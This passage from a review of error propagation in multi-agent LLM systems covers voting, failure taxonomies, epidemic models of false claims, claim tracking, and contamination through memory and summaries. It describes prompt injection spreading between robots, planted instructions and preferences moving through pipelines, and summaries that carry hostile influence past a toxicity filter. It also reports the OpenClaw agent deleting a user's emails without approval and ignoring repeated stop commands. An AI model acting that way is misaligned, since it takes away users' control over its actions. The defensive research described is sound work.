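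The result probably differed from the financial pipeline's because the later agents had more information. Each of Jamshidi and colleagues' agents received the original question and all the earlier answers, and language models' training data includes a good deal about photosynthesis. The reviewer in the financial pipeline received only the writer's text, and its training could not have supplied Boeing's costs.

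The improvement is also smaller than it appears from the amplification factor. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, whereas a single agent scored 0.792. The later agents seem to have removed some true claims along with the doubtful ones.

The lower scores at the end of the chain may also partly reflect which model was in last place. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. When Jamshidi and colleagues tried other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 in last place, compared with 0.42 in first, which suggests that position matters too.

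*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models that review their own answers without outside feedback do not reliably become more accurate, and sometimes become less so. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to find.

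Feedback from outside the model can make up for an agent's failure to notice its own mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the terminal's poorer feedback, which did little to help agents confirm that a fix had worked. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

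### Errors in a model's own history

Errors in the context can make new errors more likely, even when the next step does not depend on them. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

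To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors. They measured whether the model updated the total correctly on turn 100, counting the update as right if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to continue its context in a likely way, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

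Larger models were no less susceptible, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Keeping only the most recent turns in context helped models that did not reason first. Asking the model to recheck its total gave mixed results because the checks used up context and sometimes introduced new mistakes.

It is unclear how much self-conditioning contributes to failures in newer agents. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a model can maintain a simple counter in cases where it would lose track of the running total, but it uses models from the same Qwen3 family. Rahman and colleagues found streaks of errors in more recent agents, but these don't prove self-conditioning either, because a wrong step may leave behind a broken file that makes the next step harder, and difficult tasks produce more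 errors throughout.

These results are a reason to keep handoffs between agents narrow, since an agent with a fresh context does not see a long record of earlier mistakes. But in the financial pipeline, narrow handoffs also kept the reviewer from seeing the filings.

### Small steps with voting

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that starts every step of a task with a fresh context. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The puzzle requires moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering.

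The system makes each move in three stages:

1. Several separate calls to the model each receive the positions of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy, and propose one move and the resulting positions.
2. A program discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since such answers are more likely to be wrong.
3. The program keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes the new positions on.

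If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If each vote is right 99% of the time and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the chance of a wrong step is about one in a million. Voting would then raise the success rate of a 50-step task from 60.5% to 99.995%. Over a million steps, the chance of success would be only about one in three with a lead of three, but 99% with a lead of four. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on each step for Meyerson and colleagues to use a lead of three.

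Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), who work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, make a similar calculation for business tasks in *The Six Sigma Agent*. If five agents each make errors 5% of the time, independently, the majority will be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

These calculations hold only if the errors are independent. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, majority voting helped Gemma 3 only slightly. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by removing cases where several votes were wrong on the same move. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. They had given the model the strategy and divided the task into moves in advance, which is much harder with a task like writing a sales report.

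*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) showed how voting can fail when some steps are hard, using a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places. On most moves, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 almost never erred, but on a few moves in the larger puzzles they were wrong more than half the time. The usual mistake was to lose or add a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Voting makes the answers to these hard moves less reliable. If each vote is right only 40% of the time and the wrong votes agree, the right answer is the first to gain a three-vote lead only 23% of the time.

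One solution is to give the model slightly more context when the votes disagree. The model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the system compares the overlapping predictions. With 12 pieces in each row, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56%, but used more than four times as many tokens as voting alone. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so mixing models might help.

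Voting cannot remove an error that is already in every voter's input. If five copies of the analyst worked from the incomplete April table, all five could add it up correctly and agree on 410,000 euros.

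## How errors spread and settle when agents work together

In a one-way chain, each agent receives an error once. When agents read one another's messages over several rounds, an agent can receive the same error repeatedly, even from agents it first passed the error to.

Suppose the sales team works in a shared chat. The gatherer posts April sales of 410,000 euros, taken from the incomplete table. The analyst replies that sales have fallen 18%, and the writer adds that demand must have weakened. When the gatherer rereads the chat, the other two agents seem to support its figure, though neither has looked at the database. If the agents settle on the figure and keep treating it as true, they have reached a false consensus.

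A group can also correct itself, because an agent that doubts the figure can object and the others can reconsider.

### The MAST taxonomy

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogued how groups of agents fail, in what they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They studied 150 traces with expert annotators and sorted the failures into 14 modes. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). A language model then applied the labels on a larger scale. The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks and covers coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

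| Category | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's instructions; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
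| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking wrongly |

Several of these modes, such as repeating steps, can happen to an agent working alone. Outright breakdowns in sharing were rare. Withholding information made up 0.8% of the failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9%.

Wrong checks may matter more than their 9.1% share suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent approved an erroneous result in 66% of failed runs, compared with 14% of successful ones. The gap was also wide for two other models. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since an agent approving its own wrong answer counts as a wrong check.

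Cemri and colleagues developed MAST from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, so it fits other systems less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps, as MAST defines them, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

MAST has no separate entry for false consensus either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, criticism from the other agents wore down a correct minority view, which fits MAST's second category. In another, the agents converged on a midpoint, which doesn't fit any single MAST mode well.

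### A model of how a false claim spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the mathematics of epidemics to describe how quickly an error moves through a group of agents, which MAST's classification of failures does not cover. For a single false claim, it defines *s*ᵢ(*t*) as the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim to reject it does not count.

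The model has three other ingredients:

- The transmission rate β is the probability that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in one round, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking it.
- The communication graph *A* records who reads whom. Its entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 if not.

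Each round updates the probabilities as follows:

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that does not yet hold the claim. The product is the chance that none of the agents this agent reads passes the claim on, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one does.

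While few agents hold the claim, adoption grows by a factor of roughly 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. Here ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of the graph, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*. It measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. If *n* agents all read one another, it equals *n* − 1. The claim spreads at first if

βρ(*A*) > δ.

To estimate the rates, Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it. For five agents that all read one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The spectral radius is 4, so βρ(*A*) is 1.48, far above δ. Starting with one agent certain to hold the claim, the equation gives:

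1. In the first round, each of the other four has a 37% chance of adopting the claim. Average adoption across the group rises from 20% to 49%.
2. In the second round, an agent that has not adopted it may now hear it from several others, and its chance of adopting it rises to 59%. Average adoption reaches 78%.
3. In the third round, the chance is 75%, and average adoption reaches 92%.

Adoption of the claim eventually levels off at about 97%. The chance of adopting it doubles between the first and third rounds, although no new evidence has appeared. This increase follows from the model's assumption that every message is an independent attempt to pass the claim on, even when all the messages trace back to one source.

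The close fit is weak evidence that agents behave this way, because Xie and colleagues fitted two rates to four data points for each network. Agents also have no reason to dispute a codeword, so the low recovery rate is little guide to how often they would correct a false sales figure. In later runs with false claims in realistic tasks, the fitted recovery rates were again 0.02 or less, but the curves typically missed the data by about 17 percentage points.

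### Where the growth criterion fails

In Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain, average adoption of the codeword reached 92%, although the criterion seems to rule out any spread in a one-way chain. No agent in such a chain reads a later agent's messages, so the network has no loops and its spectral radius is zero. The criterion then becomes 0 > δ, which is never true.

The full equation works for the chain. The fitted transmission rate was 0.92 and the codeword had to cross four handoffs, so it would reach the last agent on the first pass with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%.

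The criterion tests only whether an error can keep growing by circulating. In a chain, an error moves forward and stops at the end, but the sales team's chain ends with the report sent to the mailing list. For a chain, the probability that an error passes every handoff is more useful.

The criterion is almost always satisfied in networks with loops. Any such network has a spectral radius of at least 1, so with a recovery rate of 0.025, the criterion predicts that an error will die out only if the transmission rate is below about 2.5%. At the fitted rates, checking the criterion therefore amounts to checking whether the network contains a loop. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

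### Tests in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues next tested a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the instructions of one agent in each of six common frameworks and counted how many agents relied on it.

| Framework | How the agents communicate | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain, with earlier documents visible to later agents | 100% |
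| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Through a supervisor | 100% |
| CrewAI | Through a manager | 100% |
| AutoGen | Shared chat | 100% |
| CAMEL | Shared chat | 100% |

Some of the groups that reached full adoption included an agent assigned to review the work. Like the reviewer in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, a reviewer that reads only the other agents' messages has little basis for rejecting a claim they all repeat.

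In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached an average of only 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The coordinator usually did not pass the worker's error on.

The adoption figures are probably inflated because the error entered through a notice in an agent's standing instructions, which models learn to follow. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it affected the final product in less than 12% of runs in every setting except MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the figure was 47%. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77 to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52% in CrewAI.

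An accidental error probably falls somewhere between these cases. It comes as part of another agent's finished work rather than as an isolated claim, but nobody has worded it to persuade.

Xie and colleagues also argue that groups become harder to correct as time passes. Their evidence is that more rounds of contaminated text had built up before later corrections. That would be true even if every correction worked, so it shows that late corrections have more to clean up, but not that agents resist them.

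### Tracking claims between agents

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* sits between the agents and screens every message without changing who talks to whom:

1. A model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims the system has already confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from the record go through. Claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite.
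4. The system handles the remaining, uncertain claims according to its setting. The fastest setting passes them on with a label. The balanced one verifies those from agents that combine or summarise other agents' work, and the strict one verifies all of them.
5. After a fixed number of rewrites, the system removes any claim that still contradicts the record.

Like boundary gates, this system checks text at a handoff, but it also records where each claim came from and whether anything has confirmed it. An unverified claim therefore stays unverified even if agents repeat it ten times.

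Xie and colleagues tested it in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph against the three kinds of inserted message. Costs are per usable result that was free of the planted error:

| Defence | Result free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent rechecks its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
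| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The strict setting uses almost twice as many tokens as the balanced one for a gain of one or two points, so the balanced setting seems better for most work. Two rival defences, which screened whole messages or the order in which agents act, kept the error out of the result in 79% and 76% of runs, but left a result that was both clean and usable in only 11% and 16%. The main advantage of removing individual claims appears to be that it preserves the rest of the message.

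Detecting the error was not enough to stop it. When Xie and colleagues let the system screen and verify claims but not block them, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, close to the 2.2% with no defence. Similarly, Dip and colleagues found that agents often noticed warnings about faulty counts and then ignored them.

Some individual results were worse than the averages. In LangGraph, the fastest setting kept out only 58% of the errors presented as policy, and no setting kept out more than 77% of those presented as security fixes. The verifier relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built. In the sales team's case, the figure of 410,000 euros would not contradict anything on record, so the fastest setting would pass it on with a label. Verification would help only if the verifier could query the order database. If the verifier confirmed the figure by mistake, the record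 would then support every later claim that followed from it.

### How much the architecture changes the error rate

Independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and a central coordinator reduces this to 4.4 times, according to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). These figures are often cited in arguments for putting one agent in charge. The paper compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, decentralised agents debate with one another, and hybrid teams do both.

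The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are values of Kim and colleagues' trace-level factor, which estimates from token use how much extra work coordination failures cause. So 17.2 does not mean that the team fails 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues compare failure rates with a separate task-level factor, which is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails.

A task-level factor of 17.2 would be impossible here. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 1.87. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report give slightly lower values, in the third column:

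| Architecture | Average success | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents did modestly worse than a single agent, while the three kinds of team whose members communicate did about as well as one agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of each team, such as its efficiency, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success on its own. Independent agents exchange no messages, so their factor of 17.2 cannot measure errors passing from one agent to another.

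Kim and colleagues found that checking reduces errors. Teams in which agents checked each other's work, or an orchestrator checked it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Centralised teams omitted earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% for single agents. But hybrid teams introduced new coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, in 12.4% of cases.

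Fewer factual errors did not generally mean more finished tasks, probably because agents used tokens to coordinate. Every architecture had the same token budget, so messages between agents left fewer tokens for the work. Centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% in financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, they lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%.

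### Early agreement and suppressed minorities

Averages over whole tasks cannot show what happens inside a discussion. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed multi-round discussions. In most of the tasks, three to seven agents first answered a question separately. They then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own over up to five rounds. All the agents used openly available models.

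Individual mistakes were about equally common in discussions that ended well and badly. Faulty reasoning appeared in 35% of both. The large differences were in how the group handled mistakes:

| | Successful discussions | Failed discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agreed too early | 20% | 71% |
| Agents kept a wrong framing after a correction | 8% | 60% |

The true gaps may be smaller, because the model that labelled the failed discussions was told they had failed and asked to find reasons, while the model that labelled the successful ones was not told the outcome. In hindsight, a group that agreed on a wrong answer also seems to have agreed too early, even if it behaved exactly like a group that agreed on a right one.

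Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Stated confidence then rose by 10.5 points out of 100, to 89, in discussions that ended wrong, and by 5.5 points, to 93, in those that ended right. A supervisor could hardly use such a small difference in final confidence to tell wrong answers from right ones.

A count of all the discussions outside the coding tasks, successful ones included, gives a more favourable picture of debate:

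| | Group ended right | Group ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right at the start | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Majority wrong at the start | 20.7% | 40.6% |

Pitre and colleagues stress that most wrong majorities stayed wrong. But discussion changed a wrong majority to a right one nearly six times as often as the reverse. Medical questions account for part of this difference. The majority was right at the start in only 7% of those discussions, which is so low for multiple-choice questions that many agents may have given no usable answer. Without the medical questions, the majority still changed from wrong to right in about 15% of discussions and from right to wrong in about 4%.

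Ethical judgements were the exception. Groups abandoned a correct majority in 12.3% of those discussions and recovered from a wrong one in 3.3%. The agents had no document or calculation they could use to settle a disagreement.

Correct minorities did badly. In 13.5% of discussions, at least one agent began with the right answer but the group ended with a wrong one. In only 5.8% did such a minority precede a correct result after the majority had started out wrong. Larger groups made this worse:

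| Group size | Correct minority overridden | Correct minority prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| 5 agents | 14.7% | 4.1% |
| 7 agents | 17.7% | 2.5% |

Larger groups are more likely to include at least one correct agent, so they have more chances to override one. That could explain the rise in the first column, but not why correct minorities prevailed less often.

### Whether stronger models entrench a consensus

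More capable models could make false consensus worse. They can give more persuasive reasons for a wrong answer, and if their remaining mistakes are alike, fewer agents will dissent. There is little evidence for this so far. When Pitre and colleagues compared teams built from different models on the same questions, the weaker Qwen model failed more often than OpenAI's GPT-OSS, mainly because its answers drifted from round to round. They found no significant difference in how often the teams agreed too early or ignored corrections. But these openly available models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

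Kim and colleagues found that adding agents helps less, or even lowers performance, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A simpler explanation than entrenchment is that a stronger agent leaves fewer errors for the others to correct, while the messaging overhead stays the same.

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on web research. Compared with a single agent, the best team raised the success rate from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. All three improved, though the model that did best alone improved least. These results count against a general rule that stronger models make groups stick to their mistakes, but they do not show how often a group persuaded an agent to abandon a correct answer.

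Access to evidence reduced failures much more than changes to the group did. When Pitre and colleagues gave their agents the relevant text, the failure rate on questions that require facts from several documents fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Neither expanding the group from three agents to seven nor adding a supervisor significantly reduced failures. For the sales team, this suggests that giving the analyst its own access to the order database would help more than adding agents to the chat.

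## How wrong, stale or foreign material enters an agent's context

In a group chat, an agent can at least see that a claim came from another agent. Much of the other material in its context has no such label, because the model receives everything as one text. For example, the outdated target in the sales team's shared folder looks just like a current one unless someone recorded the year next to the figure.

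*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on agents with lasting memory. It finds that researchers have worked more on storing and retrieving material than on limiting, correcting or deleting it. It also describes how a months-old summary can override fresh evidence only because the memory search ranks it higher.

### Output added to a shared history

*Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) describes an agent that queries a bank's system and gets back a long reply full of data it does not need. The whole reply stays in the context for every later step, including unrelated ones. Vishnyakova argues from experience with such systems and did not measure how often this causes mistakes.

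The same can happen with another agent's abandoned work. Suppose the gatherer queries March's data by mistake, notices the error, and then queries April's. A wide handoff gives the analyst both tables. Unless the gatherer noted that the March table was a mistake, the analyst may use the wrong table or add the two together.

A prompt injection can spread from one agent to another when a single model call controls both. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested this with two robots, Alice and Bob. In its standard set-up, one call receives both robots' observations and chooses both robots' actions. An injection that appeared only in Alice's observations also affected Bob's actions in three of five runs, and in every run of an earlier batch. Giving each robot its own call stopped this spread, even though both calls still received the same task description, subtask lists and memory. Separate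 calls gave no protection when the injection appeared in both robots' observations. Each condition had only five runs, so the exact rates are unreliable.

### Shared memory and tool registries

Agents with separate contexts can still affect one another through a shared resource. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a tool registry, a table that links each tool's name to the code that runs when an agent calls it. One agent registers a data-cleaning tool and sets it to write dates with the year first. Another agent later calls the tool by name, expecting the month first, and its analysis goes wrong even though the log shows only a successful call.

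To measure how far such material travels, Wang built a pipeline of four agents: a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, each with its own instructions and context. Wang planted unwanted material only at the planner, such as false facts or standing preferences like "always recommend Python". Any of it that appeared in a later agent's output must therefore have arrived through a message, a tool result or the shared registry.

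Wang ran each of five scenarios 20 times under each of three regimes, for a total of 300 runs. In the first regime, nothing checked the handoffs. In the second, a program compared each agent's output with trusted reference outputs before passing it on. In the third, an anomaly detector with self-adjusting thresholds screened each handoff.

| | No validation | Comparison with references | Anomaly detector |
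|---|---|---|---|
| Final output contaminated | 75% | 0% | 4% |
| At least one agent contaminated | 78% | 60% | 60% |
| All four agents contaminated | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Depth (average number of agents contaminated) | 2.34 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Without validation, the share of contaminated outputs rose from 40% at the planner to 47% at the executor, 72% at the specialist and 75% at the validator, which Wang describes as a 1.9-fold amplification.

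The increase came from runs in which the planner's output had looked clean. In 39 of the 40 runs where the planner's output was visibly contaminated, every later agent's output was too. But in at least 35 of the 75 runs with a contaminated final output, the planner's output had looked clean. A preference for Python, for instance, may not show in a plan but may still affect which language a later agent recommends. Checking only the planner's output would have missed nearly half of the contaminated final outputs.

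The 0% is a best case, because Wang produced the reference outputs before planting anything. Singh and Pawar's gates had a similar advantage because they had access to the correct figures. Many of the planted texts were instructions, which models are trained to follow, so accidental contamination may spread less readily. In 6,000 runs on ordinary tool tasks, agents succeeded almost equally often with a fresh registry for each run (74.7%) and with the two registries that persisted between runs (74.4% and 74.6%).

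The type of material affected how long it lasted. Wang planted material at the start of a conversation and tested the model again after 10 or 20 turns on other subjects. All four models still followed a planted preference at the end. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini rejected false facts, such as a wrong capital for France, but two small Qwen coding models came to accept them. Wang suggests that a model can sometimes use its training to correct a false claim about a well-known fact, but has no basis for rejecting a preference. It also has no basis for rejecting an old sales target, since no model learns a company's current target in training.

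A test run immediately after the material enters the context can miss its effect. The 20-turn test covered 12 combinations of model and material. Three of them showed no effect at first, but showed one in all five runs by the last turn.

### Summaries that lose an instruction

When a harness compacts a long history into a summary, the next model call cannot know what the summary left out.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of an agent in this way, by her own account. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent that manages its user's email and calendar, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

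Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it three times to stop while it ran commands to delete everything old. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and ended its processes.

Yue explained that her large inbox triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction when it compacted the history. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which probably never filled the context. She called trusting the agent with her real inbox a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). If she is right, the agent still had the task of clearing out email and a tool that could delete it, but no sign that she had set a condition.

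This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but she said she might have missed one. A lost instruction does not explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop. Accounts of the damage also differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

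Afterwards, the agent told Yue it had saved a rule to its memory that it must get her approval before acting. A saved rule can survive compaction, but it helps only if the harness puts it into every new context and the model follows it.

An agent can also lose context without any summarization. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the history so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change, released on 26 March 2026, that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the change cleared the reasoning again on every later turn.

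Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding the cause took more than a week because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The company later had its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to the related code repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

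### Summaries that hide what they keep

A summary can also preserve the effect of harmful material while removing the words that a filter would catch. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, call this memory laundering. They tested it in simulated online discussions:

1. The first agent to reply to a post was either hostile or constructive. Everything else was the same in both versions, including the neutral instructions for the later agents.
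2. After each message, a model updated a short running summary. The next agent saw this summary and the message it was answering.
3. A classifier scored every summary and message for toxicity from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

In 200 pairs of discussions with GPT-4o mini, every summary scored below 0.5. Even after a hostile start, the average was only 0.085. Such a summary might read that the discussion has become heated and that participants strongly disagree, which is accurate and contains no insult. To measure the influence that the filter misses, Wang and colleagues compared the messages that followed these clean-looking summaries:

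gap = E[*tox*(next message) | *tox*(summary) < 0.5, hostile start] − E[*tox*(next message) | *tox*(summary) < 0.5, neutral start]

Here *tox* is the classifier's score and E is the average. The result was 0.141 − 0.001 = 0.140.

Part of this gap came from the message the next agent was answering, which it could see along with the summary. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but the average rise in toxicity across all the later agents' messages was only 0.012. Every summary passed the filter in this test too, so the two figures should be close. Because they aren't, it is hard to tell how strongly a summary affects later agents on its own. The effect also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 0.015 even when agents saw both the summary and the message.

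Cleaning worked better before summarisation than after, because the finished summary retains little that a filter can recognise. Rewriting that summary reduced GPT-4o mini's gap only from 0.140 to 0.086, while removing hostile text from each message before the system stored and summarised it brought the gap below 0.001.

Wang and colleagues measured hostile tone rather than false facts, but the order of checking and summarising could matter for a wrong figure too. Suppose the gatherer's history contains a warning that the query returned only its first 1,000 rows, and the summary keeps just the total of 410,000 euros. A program can find the warning if it checks the history before it is summarised, but not if it reads only the summary.

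### Conventions that pass between users

Some companies give a whole team one agent with a shared memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how one user's reasonable request can cause such an agent to give another user a wrong answer. User A asks a hospital database agent to count last year's patients and gets the right answer, 0. User B asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores this exchange. When user C asks user A's question, the agent applies user B's definition and answers 2, which is wrong for user C.

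The memory kept the definition but not the fact that it applied only to user B. The agent does not mention the definition it used, so user C has no reason to suspect anything.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions of this kind and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could solve without the convention in memory. They ran each pair three times with GPT-4o. Two of the three settings used a database agent that stores earlier questions with the code that answered them. The third used an assistant that runs in Slack, a workplace chat service, and keeps every user's conversation in its context. Yang and colleagues then had a model remove personal preferences and local definitions from each exchange before it was stored. If the model could not separate these from the useful content, the system stored nothing.

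| Setting | Contaminated without cleaning | Contaminated with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack assistant | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital records, eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |

These rates show that GPT-4o readily applied one user's convention to another user's task. They are not estimates of how often this happens in practice, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose tasks related to them.

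In one Slack case, a user and the agent agreed that the general channel was only for official announcements, so the agent posted the user's meeting notes in another channel. Later, someone else asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was the general channel, but the agent posted the survey where it had put the notes, and it reached half as many people. In another case, the agent left messages with links out of a count because they were usually automated. It then did the same for a user who wanted every message counted.

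Cleaning worked well in Slack because the conventions existed only as text. In the database agent, the cleaning model removed the sentence explaining a convention but didn't change the stored code. If a user had defined "recent" as the past seven days, that condition remained in the saved query, and the agent copied it when answering another user.

A more thorough cleaner could in principle find a condition or a rounding rule, because each occupies one place in the code. Conventions that shape the whole program are harder to remove. For these, cleaning reduced contamination only from 44% to 41% in MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% in eICU.

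Most of the resulting failures were silent. Without cleaning, 98% of the failures in eICU were confident wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. In MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated set of tables, 59% were wrong answers. The altered code broke down completely more often there, so the user could see that something had failed.

### Separate contexts and their cost

Giving each agent its own context is the most direct defence, and the robot experiment shows that it can stop material from spreading. But material can still spread by other routes. When Wang ran each tool call in a fresh context, contamination in GPT-4o mini fell from 75% to 50%. Every agent in Wang's pipeline already had its own context, yet most final outputs were contaminated.

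Disabling the memory tool may not be enough either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents had been given harmful goals by their instructions. Without the memory tool, some of them still passed those goals to later agents through shared files. A folder like the sales team's therefore needs the same controls as a memory.

The main argument against isolation is that it can keep agents from information they need. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, for example, it kept the reviewer from seeing the company filings.

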